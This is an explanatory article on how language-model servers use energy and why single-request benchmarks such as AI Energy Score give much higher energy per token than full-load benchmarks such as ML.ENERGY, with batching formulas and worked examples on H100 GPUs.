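# Why single-request energy benchmarks for language models may not match large-scale serving

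## How a language model server uses energy

Large language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Researchers report the models' energy use per token or per request. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word. A request is one prompt and the answer the model generates.

The energy a server uses per token depends on how many requests it handles at once as well as on the model. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, served seven configurations of openly available models on a machine with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, both one request at a time and with a queue that kept the machine full. Each generated token took 6.6 times as much energy on average when requests ran one at a time, and between 2.9 and 18.5 times as much in individual comparisons.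 The models, the GPUs and the lengths of prompts and answers were the same in both conditions. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, found three- to fivefold gaps in energy use when they varied the number of requests handled together.

Some widely cited energy figures come from serving one request at a time. Production services process many requests at once (batching), distribute large models over many GPUs and servers, and accept long contexts, in which the prompt and the answer so far can total hundreds of thousands of tokens. Whether each of these differences raises or lowers the energy per token depends on how a server uses its time and power.

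### From prompt to answer

A model consists mostly of weights (also called parameters), which are numbers set during training. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, has about 70 billion weights. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) calculates that they take up 140 GB at two bytes each. One H100 GPU has only 80 GB of memory, so a server has to split the weights over several GPUs. Llama-3-70B is a dense model, which means it uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only some of its weights, called active parameters, for each token.

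When a request arrives, the server begins with prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. For each prompt token, every layer of the model computes a key and a value, two sets of numbers that later tokens need to take that token into account. The server keeps them in GPU memory as the KV cache so that the model does not have to reprocess the entire text each time it adds a token.

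In the next phase, decode, the model generates the answer one token per step, because each token depends on those before it. At every step the GPU reads the active weights. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes how the GPU also reads the request's entire KV cache at each step and appends one new entry to it. A 300-token answer therefore takes about 300 passes through the weights.

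The size of the cache follows from the design of the model. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, and each layer stores eight sets of 128 numbers for the key and as many for the value, at two bytes per number:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

A 2,000-token prompt takes up about 0.66 GB of memory, which is little compared with 140 GB for the weights, but a longer context takes up more relative to the weights.

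### Why memory speed sets the pace

A GPU has to fetch a weight from memory before it can calculate with it. An H100 can fetch 3.35 terabytes per second and perform about 990 trillion operations per second, so it must perform about 295 operations per byte fetched to keep its arithmetic units busy. Singh shows that decode for a single request involves about one operation per byte, because each weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition. At that ratio, the arithmetic units are busy about a third of one percent of the time.

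Prefill is not subject to this limit because the GPU can fetch each weight once and use it for every token of the prompt. A prompt of 1,000 tokens gives roughly 1,000 operations per byte, well above 295, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

Decode can gain some of the same advantage if the server advances several requests in one step. Such a group is a batch, and the number of requests in it is the batch size. The requests share one reading of the weights, which is why batching lowers the energy of each token, but each has a KV cache of its own. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the resulting lower bound on the time of a decode step, valid for small batches:

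minimum step time = (weights + batch size × KV cache per request) ÷ memory bandwidth

For one short request to Llama-3-70B on eight H100s, the cache adds little to the data read, and the combined bandwidth is 26.8 terabytes per second. The bound is then 140 GB ÷ 26.8 TB/s, or 5.2 milliseconds per token, which allows about 190 tokens per second. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* gives the equivalent bound for a single H100 with its memory full. Reading all of that memory once takes 24 milliseconds, which allows about 42 tokens per second.

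Real servers fall short of these bounds, sometimes by a lot. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed single-request decode for a 7-billion-parameter model and found that an H100 reached only 27% of its peak memory bandwidth, while an L4, a much slower GPU, reached 81%. Part of the difference comes from the host processor, which has to launch each of the many small programs in a decode step. A slow GPU is still reading memory while the host prepares the next launch, but a fast GPU finishes sooner and has to wait. When Chen recorded the whole sequence of launches and replayed it as a unit, the H100 ran 1.26 times as fast and the L4 only 1.03 times. That speedup brings the H100 to only about 34% of its peak, so the launch overhead removed in this test explains only part of the shortfall. Whatever the cause of the delays, they add to energy use because a GPU still draws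 power while it waits.

### Power, energy and waiting

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy. One watt is one joule per second, and energy is power multiplied by time:

E = P × t

Where power varies, P is the average over the period. A watt-hour (Wh) is one watt for an hour, or 3,600 joules (J).

A GPU can draw less power while generating tokens than while processing a prompt and still use more energy, because generation takes many decode steps. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one NVIDIA H200 GPU with four prompts of 2,048 tokens. The GPU drew about 559 W when it processed the prompts and generated a single token for each, and about 273 W on average when it went on to generate 128. In a batch of 16 prompts of the same length, generating 512 tokens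 per request instead of one raised the energy of the whole run from 1,028 J to 11,455 J.

Chung and colleagues divide the power of a GPU into two parts. A GPU draws static power regardless of activity, and it draws additional dynamic power when it calculates or accesses memory. A GPU that spends much of a step waiting still draws static power for the whole step while doing little work.

A GPU draws power even when it is doing no work. In *The Model Parking Tax*, Vadari (2026) measured an idle H100, which has a limit of 700 W, at 72 W with no program loaded and 122 W once a program had opened a connection to the GPU. The extra 50 W came from the clock, which rises to full speed when a program connects and stays there. The size of the model had no measurable effect, and a real 7-billion-parameter model and an empty block of memory of similar size gave readings within 0.03 W of each other. A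 newer B200 went from 182 W to 234 W in the same test.

Such idling is common. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) monitored 756 GPUs at an academic cluster for 31 days. Programs were loaded but almost inactive for 19.7% of their running time, and these intervals used 10.7% of the energy. The cluster ran training and experiments as well as model serving, so the percentages do not apply directly to a commercial service.

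### A worked example

For a machine that generates tokens at a steady rate, the formula for energy becomes

energy per token = power ÷ tokens per second

One of the models that Yang and Armour ran with a single request at a time was a dense 70-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, built on Llama. The eight H100s drew 3.2 kW and used 33 J per generated token, which implies a speed of about 97 tokens per second. For an answer of 300 tokens at that rate:

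3,200 W ÷ 97 tokens per second ≈ 33 J per token

300 tokens × 33 J = 9,900 J

9,900 J ÷ 3,600 J per Wh = 2.75 Wh

These numbers cover only the GPU boards; the rest of the server and the building use additional energy. The speed is about half of the 190 tokens per second that memory bandwidth would allow. At Vadari's idle reading of 122 W each, eight H100s would draw 976 W, or about 30% of the 3,200 W. The GPUs would therefore have used about 10 of the 33 joules even if they had been idle for the same length of time. This share is approximate because the two measurements come from different machines.

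Data-centre operators often use tokens per second per watt, which is the inverse of energy per token. Here it is 97 ÷ 3,200, or about 0.03 tokens per joule.

In *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026) model the energy of each token generated during decode as a constant plus three terms: one for the token's share of the weights read, one for the KV cache read and written, and one for the time the token takes. After they fitted the formula to each combination of model and hardware, its estimates for new workloads came within 3.73% of the measured averages. The formula needs the measured decode time as an input, so on its own it is better for explaining energy use than for predicting it. The time term shows why a faster server can use less energy per token while moving the same amount of data.

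### Energy per token against energy per request

Part of the energy of a request does not depend on the length of the answer. This part consists mainly of prefill, together with some setting up. The rest recurs with every decode step. For a batch of requests with equally long answers, Vellaisamy and colleagues write:

energy of the batch = fixed energy + output length × energy per step

Dividing a batch's energy by the batch size gives energy per request, and dividing that by the output length gives energy per token. The two can move in opposite directions. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a batch of 16 and prompts of about 4,000 tokens, lengthening the answers from 10 to 512 tokens cut energy per token from 7.46 J to 0.72 J but raised energy per request from about 74 J to about 371 J. The energy of the whole batch rose from 1.19 kJ to 5.93 kJ.

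A straight line through those two points gives a fixed energy of about 69 J per request, plus about 0.59 J for each further token. The fixed energy adds 6.9 J per token when spread over 10 tokens, but only 0.13 J when spread over 512. Nearly all of the apparent gain in efficiency therefore comes from dividing the fixed energy among more tokens. A straight line is a simplification, and the researchers' own fits were off by more than a quarter for some of the shortest runs. They also found that each step uses more energy in very long answers, so the average energy per token eventually rises again.

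Energy use per token can depend heavily on the lengths of the prompt and answer. In *SweetSpot*, Pizzini Cavagna, Esposito and colleagues (2026) tested models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on H100s, with prompts and answers of 64 to 4,096 tokens. The least efficient combination of lengths used up to 33 times as much energy per token as the most efficient. Efficiency was worst for long prompts with very short answers, where a large fixed amount of energy is spread over few generated tokens.

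In other cases, energy per token and energy per request rise together. Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, on one B200 at the largest batch size that each task allowed. In ordinary conversation, it used 0.151 J per token and 95 J per answer. On hard science questions, where it wrote out its reasoning first, it used 0.312 J per token and 2,192 J per answer. Each token took about twice as much energy and each answer had 11 times as many tokens, so an answer took 23 times as much energy. Estimating the energy used to answer a question therefore requires the figure per request, or the figure per token together with a realistic answer length.

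### Which tokens to count

Researchers do not agree on what to divide by. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues set out two definitions from earlier work:

energy per token = total energy ÷ output tokens

energy per token = total energy ÷ (input tokens + output tokens)

*Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (2026) uses the second definition, which counts both prompt and answer tokens. Suppose a request with a 2,000-token prompt and a 300-token answer takes 9,900 J in total. The first definition, which counts only answer tokens, gives 33 J per token, and the second gives 4.3 J. The results differ by a factor of almost eight, which is larger than the average gap between single-request and busy serving in Yang and Armour's test. *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) reports energy per input token and per output token separately. For input, it must also distinguish real tokens from padding, the filler that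 brings shorter prompts in a batch up to the length of the longest.

The energy counted in the numerator also varies. Niu and colleagues measure decode alone, which isolates the energy used repeatedly during generation. A measurement that includes prefill attributes the energy used to process the prompt to the generated tokens, so a long prompt makes each token appear to use more energy. But *The Cost of Context* (2026) criticizes common estimates based on output tokens for leaving out prompts, because document summarization and coding assistants often take in far more text than they produce.

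From here on, energy per token means energy divided by generated tokens, with prefill energy included, unless a source counts differently.

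## What single-request and full-load benchmarks measure

Energy per token depends on how many requests a server handles together, so anyone designing an energy benchmark has to decide how busy to keep the server. A single-request benchmark runs one request at a time, while a full-load benchmark keeps a queue of requests waiting so that the server's batch stays as full as possible. Both report joules or watt-hours per request, but under very different loads.

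### How AI Energy Score tests a model

AI Energy Score is a single-request benchmark that rates models by the energy they use on a fixed set of tasks. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models and datasets, launched it in February 2025 (*Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings*, 2025). Earlier studies had also measured energy use directly. *From Words to Watts* (Samsi et al., 2023) measured Meta's LLaMA models on two generations of NVIDIA GPUs, and *Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2024) compared models by the energy they needed for 1,000 inferences. AI Energy Score, which Luccioni co-leads, also reports energy per 1,000 queries.

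The benchmark covers ten tasks, including summarization and image classification. For text generation, the documentation of AI Energy Score sets out this procedure:

1. Take 1,000 prompts in equal shares from three public datasets. They total 369,139 tokens, or about 369 per prompt.
2. Load the model with Transformers, a general-purpose library for running models, in FP16, a number format that takes two bytes per weight.
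3. Run the prompts on NVIDIA H100 GPUs with a batch size of 1.
4. Read the GPU's energy use during preprocessing, prefill and decode, and add the three together.
5. Do the whole set ten times and average the results.

The software also records energy for the processor and main memory, but the score excludes them because they vary more between machines.

Text-generation models fall into three size classes. Class A models would fit on a consumer GPU, class B models fit on one H100, and class C models are larger. The documentation puts the upper limit of class B at 66 billion weights, which looks like a mistake because 66 billion weights at two bytes each take up 132 GB, and an H100 has 80 GB. With the 20% memory overhead that the documentation assumes, the limit would be about 33 billion.

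Within each class, AI Energy Score divides the range from the lowest to the highest energy into five equal bands and gives five stars to models in the lowest band. A model's stars therefore depend on the other models in its group. On the project's December 2025 leaderboard, Microsoft's Phi-4 has one star at 28.74 Wh per 1,000 queries, while Google's Gemma-3-4b-pt has four stars at 34.39 Wh. Phi-4 got its star in February, and Gemma's December group included a model at 81.82 Wh, which widened the bands. Watt-hours are a safer comparison than stars for models tested on different dates.

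### Why the batch size is 1

The project uses a batch size of 1 for every model so that differences in batching don't affect the comparison. According to its documentation, however, "larger batch sizes are often employed in scaled systems" because they make better use of the hardware.

This argument is reasonable, partly because no larger batch size would suit all models equally. A batch of 64 might leave a GPU underused with a 1-billion-parameter model and run out of memory with a 30-billion-parameter one. But any model that fits on the hardware can usually run one request.

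Using a common batch size makes the scores comparable, but that only supports ranking the models. The documentation also presents the scores as a foundation for estimating total inference energy, and suggests multiplying them by the number of tasks in a given period. For a busy service, that estimate is accurate only if the score is close to the service's actual energy per query, which a common batch size does not ensure.

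### How long the answers are

The published procedure gives the prompt length but not the answer length. Run files for several models that the project placed on Hugging Face in October 2024 set every answer to exactly ten tokens, as does a file there from January 2025. These files come from A100 GPUs, so they do not prove that the official H100 tests used ten tokens.

The official scores do point to short answers, though. QwQ-32B-Preview, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba, scored 54.56 Wh per 1,000 queries:

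54.56 Wh × 3,600 J per Wh ÷ 1,000 = 196 J per query

The model's weights take up 64 GB, and an H100 needs at least 19 milliseconds to read them for each token. Even if the GPU drew only the 122 W that Vadari measured on an idle H100 with a program connected, each token would take at least 2.3 J, so 196 J would be enough for at most 84 tokens. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so it would rarely finish within 84 tokens unless the test cut it off.

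Quoting the score as the energy of a chatbot reply can mislead, because the small batch raises energy per token and the short answer lowers energy per query.

### What version 2 changed

The second version, released on 4 December 2025, mainly added a comparison of models with and without reasoning. Fortune (2025) reported that the project tested 40 open models and found that those using reasoning took, on average, 30 times as much energy for 1,000 prompts as models that lacked it or had it switched off.

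Gaps for individual models can be much larger. The December leaderboard lists five small models in both modes. Energy use rose from 11.83 to 547 Wh per 1,000 queries for Qwen3-0.6B, a factor of 46, and from 18.35 to 12,791 Wh for SmolLM3-3B, a factor of almost 700. If the ordinary test still capped answers at ten tokens, the cap explains part of each gap, because an ordinary chatbot reply is far longer than that even without reasoning.

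AI Energy Score still seems to use a batch size of 1, which is how Yang and Armour described it in October 2026.

A related software package, *AI Energy Benchmarks* on PyPI, allows for other conditions. It uses the project's prompts in its examples, and can run a model directly in PyTorch or send requests to a server running vLLM, a widely used serving program. The developers recommend PyTorch for comparing models and vLLM for testing production deployments. They warn that results from the two are "not directly comparable" because vLLM adds batching, scheduling and network traffic.

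### Measuring a server in its steady state

ML.ENERGY, a project at the University of Michigan, is a full-load benchmark. Its developers wanted results that would hold for real services, because others use them to plan energy supply and make long-term projections. They submit all the requests in a dataset to a vLLM server at once (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*).

The server uses continuous batching, admitting a new request as soon as another finishes. The batch grows until it reaches the server's batch limit, stays there while the queue lasts, and shrinks once the queue is empty. Only the middle period, called the steady state, counts towards the result. At the start and end of the run the batch is smaller, so each token takes more energy.

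A meter cannot isolate one request in such a server, because requests begin and end at different times and share every step with others. The researchers therefore calculate an average:

energy per request = (steady-state energy ÷ tokens generated in the steady state) × average answer length

In their later study, Chung and colleagues used this method to calculate 95 J per answer for Qwen 3 32B in conversation, multiplying 0.151 J per token by an average of 627 tokens. The method spreads prefill energy evenly over the generated tokens. It gives a sound average for the dataset but would understate the energy used by a request with an unusually long prompt and a short answer.

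The researchers prefer to report energy per response because models differ in how much they write. Mistral Large's answers were 36% longer on average than Mixtral 8×7B's, and a per-token figure would not reflect that difference. They also insist on measured power. Estimates that assume a GPU always draws its rated maximum were too high in nearly every case, by a factor of 4.1 at worst.

The 2025 paper covers 40 model architectures on A100 and H100 GPUs. The January 2026 study, *Where Do the Joules Go?*, extends this to 46 models, seven tasks and 1,858 configurations on H100s and B200s. In February 2026, the ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Release* announced a new version of the public leaderboard with a rewritten benchmark program.

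The researchers vary the number of GPUs and the batch limit for each model, which is why there are so many configurations. "Full" means that a server has reached its chosen limit, so a server limited to eight requests is in a steady state whenever it is handling eight, even though the GPU could handle many more. The larger limits, or the configuration with the lowest energy, give the figure for a heavily used server.

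### Keeping a queue in front of the server

Yang and Armour compared models' abilities with their energy use by measuring energy while the models answered questions from seven standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills. They tested 86 sets of published weights. Many can run with reasoning on or off, and counting each mode separately gave 134 configurations. The six hardware platforms ranged from a desktop GPU to a server with eight H100s.

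The tests used vLLM's default batch limit, which was 256 requests on three of the platforms and up to 1,024 on the other three. The test program kept 1.5 times that many requests open (384 and up to 1,536, respectively), so there was always a backlog, and vLLM set how many ran at once. That number can be well below the limit when long answers fill the GPU's memory.

The researchers used the server's token counts to find when it was active, and discarded the first 10% and last 15% of that time. The end of a run needs trimming because a few long answers continue after the rest have finished, and the GPU can still draw a lot of power while generating tokens for a small batch.

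Answers could run much longer than in AI Energy Score, with caps of about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens depending on the test. In models that can run with or without reasoning, the caps still cut off an average of 17% of answers with reasoning on and 3% with it off. The measured energy for the longest reasoning tasks is therefore somewhat lower than it would be if every answer had finished.

### Measuring at the wall

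MLPerf is an industry benchmark suite in which participants submit results for their own systems. It mainly measures speed, but participants can also report energy per inference or inferences per joule using a companion method called MLPerf Power. Yang and Armour note that each system must meet an accuracy requirement for the task, so participants can't save energy by degrading the model too far.

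IntuitionLabs says the method takes measurements at the wall outlet. A wall reading includes the host processor, main memory, fans and power supply losses, which a GPU sensor doesn't measure. But energy reporting is optional, so the results cover only systems whose makers chose to submit energy data.

The four designs differ in much more than the number of requests:

| | AI Energy Score | ML.ENERGY, as in Chung and colleagues | Yang and Armour | MLPerf Power |
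|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in progress | 1 | Held at the batch limit, which varies by configuration | As many as vLLM admits from a constant backlog | Varies by submission |
| Software | Transformers | vLLM | vLLM | Varies by submission |
| Precision | FP16 for text generation | 16-bit by default; 8-bit where developers supply it | As published: 16-bit, 8-bit or about 4-bit | Varies, subject to an accuracy requirement |
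| Prompts and answers | Prompts average 369 tokens; answers of 10 tokens in early run files | Answers average 717 tokens in conversation and 6,988 in problem solving | Test questions; answers capped at about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens | Set by the task |
| GPUs | One H100, or several for the largest models | One to eight H100s or B200s | One, two or eight, on six platforms | Varies by submission |
| Measurement boundary | GPU | GPU | GPU | Whole system at the wall |

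Dividing a figure from one benchmark by a figure from another does not isolate the effect of batching, because the GPUs, the software and the answer lengths also differ. QwQ-32B-Preview used 196 J per query in AI Energy Score, and Qwen 3 32B, a model of the same size, used 95 J per response in ML.ENERGY's conversation task. The ratio is about 2 per response, but if QwQ's answers were ten tokens long, it would be about 130 per token (19.6 J against 0.151 J). Yang and Armour's average factor of 6.6 is better evidence of the effect of batching, because only the number of requests in progress changed.

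### What each design can answer

A single-request benchmark is useful for comparing how much GPU energy models use on the same prompts under the same conditions. It can also approximate real use when one person runs a model on their own computer, where there may be no other requests to batch. Yang and Armour cite another project, *Intelligence per Watt*, that studies this kind of local use and runs mostly at batch size 1.

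A full-load benchmark is better for estimating how efficient a busy server can be, and for choosing a configuration. ML.ENERGY lets an operator set a limit on response time and find the configuration that meets it with the least energy. Full load also shows the effect of model properties that matter little for one request. Microsoft's Phi-3 Small has almost twice as many weights as Phi-3 Mini, but *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* found that Small can use less energy at large batch sizes. Mini's KV cache takes three times as much memory, so fewer requests fit on the GPU at once.

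A full-load figure still differs from a service's average over a day, because the tests deliberately exclude slack periods and real services have quiet hours. At Vadari's idle power reading, eight H100s would use about 11.7 kWh in twelve hours, none of which would be included in a full-load test. Yang and Armour warn against applying their results to lighter loads. For a service with uneven traffic, a full-load result is closer to a lower bound on GPU energy with that model, hardware and configuration.

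Measuring only GPU energy leaves out more. Chung and colleagues justify it by saying that GPUs are the largest consumer, at 50–70% of the power data centres provision, and that the same GPU model behaves similarly in different machines. The other 30–50% is for processors, networking, cooling and everything else.

What a measurement includes can change which machine looks more efficient. Yang and Armour tested NVIDIA's GB10, a small desktop system that combines processor and GPU in one package, against the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU. The GB10 used 0.61 times as much energy as the workstation card when they counted only the GPU part of its package, but 1.03 times as much when they counted the whole package. The GPU-only reading omits the GB10's memory, whereas the reading for the workstation card includes the card's memory.

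## How batching lowers the energy of each token

A server reads the model's weights once for all the requests in a batch, but it reads a separate KV cache for each request. The first few requests added to a batch therefore save the most energy per token.

For a batch of b requests, a decode step takes roughly

t(b) = W + H × b

W is the time the GPUs need to read the weights once, and H is the time they need to read one request's KV cache. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *inference-fleet-sim*, use this formula in a program that estimates how many GPUs a service needs. Every request in the batch receives one token per step, so the server generates b tokens in t(b) seconds. If the GPUs together draw P(b) watts, then

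energy per token = P(b) × t(b) ÷ b = P(b) × (W ÷ b + H)

The energy per token includes all of W with one request, but only 1/32 of W with a batch of 32 requests. It includes all of H in both cases. The formula covers only decode. Batching saves less energy per token in prefill, which already uses each weight for many tokens.

### Why requests share weights but not caches

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a GPU performs per byte it fetches. For the work that uses the weights, it roughly equals the batch size, rising from about 1 for a single request to 128 for a batch of 128. Singh calculates that memory limits this work on an H100 until the batch reaches about 295, when the intensity is high enough to keep the GPU's arithmetic units busy. Past that point, the GPU has no spare capacity for the arithmetic each new request adds, so the step takes longer than W + H × b.

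For attention, the part of the model that compares the new token with the earlier ones, the GPU reads a separate KV cache for each request. Adding requests to a batch therefore increases the data to fetch as fast as the arithmetic, and the intensity stays the same. Many models improve the ratio within each request by having several attention heads (parallel copies of the comparison) share the same stored keys and values. With groups of eight heads, as in Llama-3-70B, the intensity rises to about 8 operations per byte, still far below 295.

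Measurements from two studies support this account and show that the caches set the limit at large batch sizes. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) compared decode steps of OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, at a batch size of 1 and at the largest batch that fitted in memory. With the larger batch, the multiplications that use the weights did more computation per byte read from memory, while the ratio for attention hardly changed. Attention was then reading memory as fast as the hardware allowed, and the researchers concluded that this was why throughput stopped rising. *SLIM* (2026) reports a similar pattern for batches with a lot of text in progress. Attention took up most of the step at batch sizes above 64, and at 256 it used about 90% of the memory bandwidth.

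Niu and colleagues tested the split between shared weights and private caches by counting bytes. For a dense model, it implies

bytes read per token = weights ÷ batch size + KV cache of one request

They compared this sum with the memory reads that hardware counters recorded on NVIDIA's GH200, whose GPU is of the same generation as the H100. For three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and batches of 4 to 16 requests, the two differed by less than 0.2% on average, which confirms that the GPU fetches the weights once per step and each request's cache separately.

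The two terms are equal when the batch size equals the size of the weights divided by the size of one request's cache. For Llama-3-70B with 2,000 tokens per request, that is 140 GB ÷ 0.66 GB, or about 212 requests. Longer contexts lower this number.

The energy of each token depends on how long it takes as well as on the bytes read, so halving the bytes does not halve the energy. In Niu and colleagues' fitted formula for Qwen2.5-7B on the GH200, each gigabyte of weights adds about 0.12 J, each gigabyte of cache adds 0.18 J, and each second adds about 140 J. With 12 requests of about 6,000 tokens each, the model used 0.323 J per token. Its weights, about 14 GB shared among the 12 requests, accounted for roughly 0.14 J of that. The cache added 0.06 J, and nearly all of the remaining 0.12 J came from the time term. These shares come from a statistical fit, and a meter could not measure them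 separately. Batching reduces the weight term directly and the time term indirectly, because more requests advance in each step.

In each comparison, Niu and colleagues held the context length fixed and roughly doubled the batch, from 6 requests to 12 or from 12 to 28. Energy per token fell by 33 to 47%, as one would expect in the range where weights still affect energy use.

In these formulas, b is the number of requests that receive a token in a step, which can be well below the server's batch limit. The same researchers started batches of 16 or 32 requests and let them finish in four groups, with no new requests replacing them. Their formula predicted energy to within 1% when they used the real average batch size, but the largest errors grew to between 8 and 10% when they used the starting size.

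In MoE models, W itself depends on the batch. These models consist partly of experts, which are separate blocks of weights, and send each token to only a few of them. A single request reads only the experts its token needs, but a batch reads every expert that any of its tokens needs. Yang and Armour ran two large Qwen MoE models with between 14 and 131 requests in progress, and estimated that each step used 27 to 97% of the experts, assuming that tokens spread evenly over them. Until nearly all the experts are in use, a new request adds to the weights read. Dividing the active weights by the batch size therefore overstates the saving, and Niu and colleagues warn against it.

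### How power rises with batch size

A larger batch also makes the GPU draw more power. As Chung and colleagues explain, more of its arithmetic and memory circuits are active at once. A companion paper by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), *The 1/W Law*, puts the power of an H100 at about 300 W for one request and 600 W for a batch of 128. Between these it uses a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

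P(b) = 300 + 300 ÷ (1 + e^(4.2 − log₂ b)) watts per GPU

Power is halfway between the curve's lower and upper limits when log₂ b is 4.2, or about 18 requests. At 128 requests the formula gives 583 W, about 3% below the stated 600 W, and it never exceeds 600 W at any batch size.

In *GPU-to-Grid*, Liang, Chung and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic curves of power against batch size to ML.ENERGY's H100 measurements of five models, from Llama 3.1 8B on one GPU to Llama 3.1 405B on eight. They wanted to steady the voltage of a local power grid by changing the batch sizes in a data centre. For all five models, power rose with batch size and then levelled off. The larger models drew more power, and their power levelled off at smaller batches.

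Their controller never sets a batch size below 8, because smaller batches cut throughput a lot without generating each user's tokens faster. The formula t(b) = W + H × b predicts this, since W makes up nearly all of the step time when batches are small, and removing a request saves almost no time.

The lower end of the power curve is less certain than the upper end. *The 1/W Law* calls the 300 W "idle" power, but that figure applies to a GPU that is serving a request, and Vadari measured 122 W on an idle H100 with a program connected. The power for one request also varies between models. In Yang and Armour's single-request test, eight H100s drew 3.2 kW (400 W per GPU) for a dense 70-billion-parameter model and 1.7 to 1.9 kW (210 to 240 W per GPU) for MoE models. The curve's 300 W falls between these per-GPU figures.

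A GPU draws static power and reads the model's weights whatever the batch size, so it can use half of its full-load power even when it generates one token at a time.

### A worked example

*inference-fleet-sim* gives W = 4.0 ms and H = 0.32 ms for Llama-3-70B on a server with H100s, at contexts of about 8,000 tokens. Its developers set these constants by hand to match published hardware data. Taking a server with eight GPUs and the power curve above, the calculation for a batch of 8 is:

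power: 8 × 369 W = 2,952 W

step time: 4.0 + 0.32 × 8 = 6.56 ms

energy per token: 2,952 W × 0.00656 s ÷ 8 = 2.4 J

The same steps give the other rows:

| Batch size | Power of eight GPUs | Step time | Tokens per second | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 kW | 4.3 ms | 230 | 10.5 J |
| 8 | 3.0 kW | 6.6 ms | 1,220 | 2.4 J |
| 32 | 4.1 kW | 14.2 ms | 2,250 | 1.8 J |
| 128 | 4.7 kW | 45.0 ms | 2,850 | 1.6 J |

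As the batch grows from 1 request to 128, power rises 1.9-fold and throughput 12-fold, so energy per token falls by a factor of 6.4. Most of the saving comes from the first eight requests. Increasing the batch from 32 to 128 saves only 9% and makes each user wait three times as long for every token.

The curve flattens around b = W ÷ H, which is 12.5 here. At that batch size, each token's share of W equals H, so its share of the step is 2H. Doubling the batch reduces this to 1.5H, which saves 25% of the energy per token if power stays the same. Doubling from b = 50 to b = 100 saves only 10%. The time per token stays above H at any batch size.

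The developers' constants for two older GPUs, the A100 and the A10G, give similar ratios of W to H (12.3 and 13.3). Faster memory shortens both terms, so it speeds up the server but doesn't much change the batch size at which the savings run out.

The constants themselves may be wrong. At two bytes per weight, reading the weights can't take only 4.0 ms, because eight H100s need at least 5.2 ms to read 140 GB. *The 1/W Law* uses 6.72 ms. The 0.32 ms for H looks too long, since reading the cache of an 8,000-token request should take eight H100s about 0.1 ms, unless H also includes other work that grows with the batch.

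Chen and colleagues also calculate a speed for Llama 3.1 70B from the hardware's specifications: 2,716 tokens per second with 22 requests. That is a step of 8.1 ms. Subtracting 6.72 ms and dividing by 22 leaves H = 0.063 ms, about what it takes to read a 4,000-token cache at 80% of peak bandwidth. With these values and the same power curve, the results are quite different:

| Batch size | Step time | Tokens per second | Energy per token |
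|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 ms | 150 | 16.5 J |
| 8 | 7.2 ms | 1,110 | 2.7 J |
| 32 | 8.7 ms | 3,660 | 1.1 J |
| 128 | 14.8 ms | 8,660 | 0.54 J |

With the second set of constants, W ÷ H is 107 and energy per token falls by a factor of 31. Going from 32 requests to 128 cuts energy per token in half, compared with 9% under the first set. The two sets agree fairly well at a batch size of 8 but differ threefold at 128, because H has little effect in small batches and a large effect in big ones. The second set is probably too optimistic for a full server, which also has to prefill new prompts and move data between GPUs.

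The formula shows why energy per token falls with batching and why it stops falling, but calculating the reduction factor for a particular server requires good values of W and H, which have to be measured.

### One request against a full server

The most direct test is Yang and Armour's comparison of single-request and full-load serving on eight H100s. They tested seven configurations: three MoE models, each with reasoning on and off, and the dense 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The requests came from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. For the single-request runs, they used the same prompt and answer lengths as in the full-load runs and measured each configuration for 256 seconds after the server had warmed up.

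With one request in progress, the server generated 71 to 190 tokens per second. Energy per token rose with the number of active parameters, from 9.8 J for a model with 12 billion active parameters to 33 J for the dense 70-billion-parameter model. For any one configuration, the figures from the mathematics and programming tests were within 8% of each other.

Energy per token was on average 6.6 times higher with one request. This is the geometric mean of the ratios from 14 pairs of results, which ranged from 2.9 to 18.5. Throughput was 11 times lower with one request, but power was only 1.5 times lower, so each token should take about 7 times more energy (11 divided by 1.5), close to the measured factor.

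These averages resemble those in the first table above, where throughput changed 12-fold and power 1.9-fold, but the resemblance is partly luck because the single-request figures differ. The table gives 10.5 J per token for a single request on a dense 70-billion-parameter model, while Yang and Armour measured 33 J. Their server drew 400 W per GPU instead of 304 W and took about 10 ms per token instead of 4.3 ms.

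Even 10 ms is twice as long as reading the weights should take, and the gap is wider for MoE models. At two bytes each, 12 billion active parameters take up 24 GB, which eight H100s can read in 0.9 ms. But each token used 9.8 J at a power draw of 1.7 to 1.9 kW, so it took between 5 and 6 ms. The GPUs must have spent most of each step on something other than reading weights, and their low power draw is consistent with a lot of waiting. Two likely causes are the time the host processor takes to launch work on the GPUs and the time the eight GPUs take to exchange results at every layer.

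Much of this overhead occurs once per step, whatever the batch size, so requests in a batch share it as they share the weights. In practice, W is therefore the whole fixed time of a step. In a single-request benchmark, all of that time counts toward one token, including delays that have little to do with the model's size.

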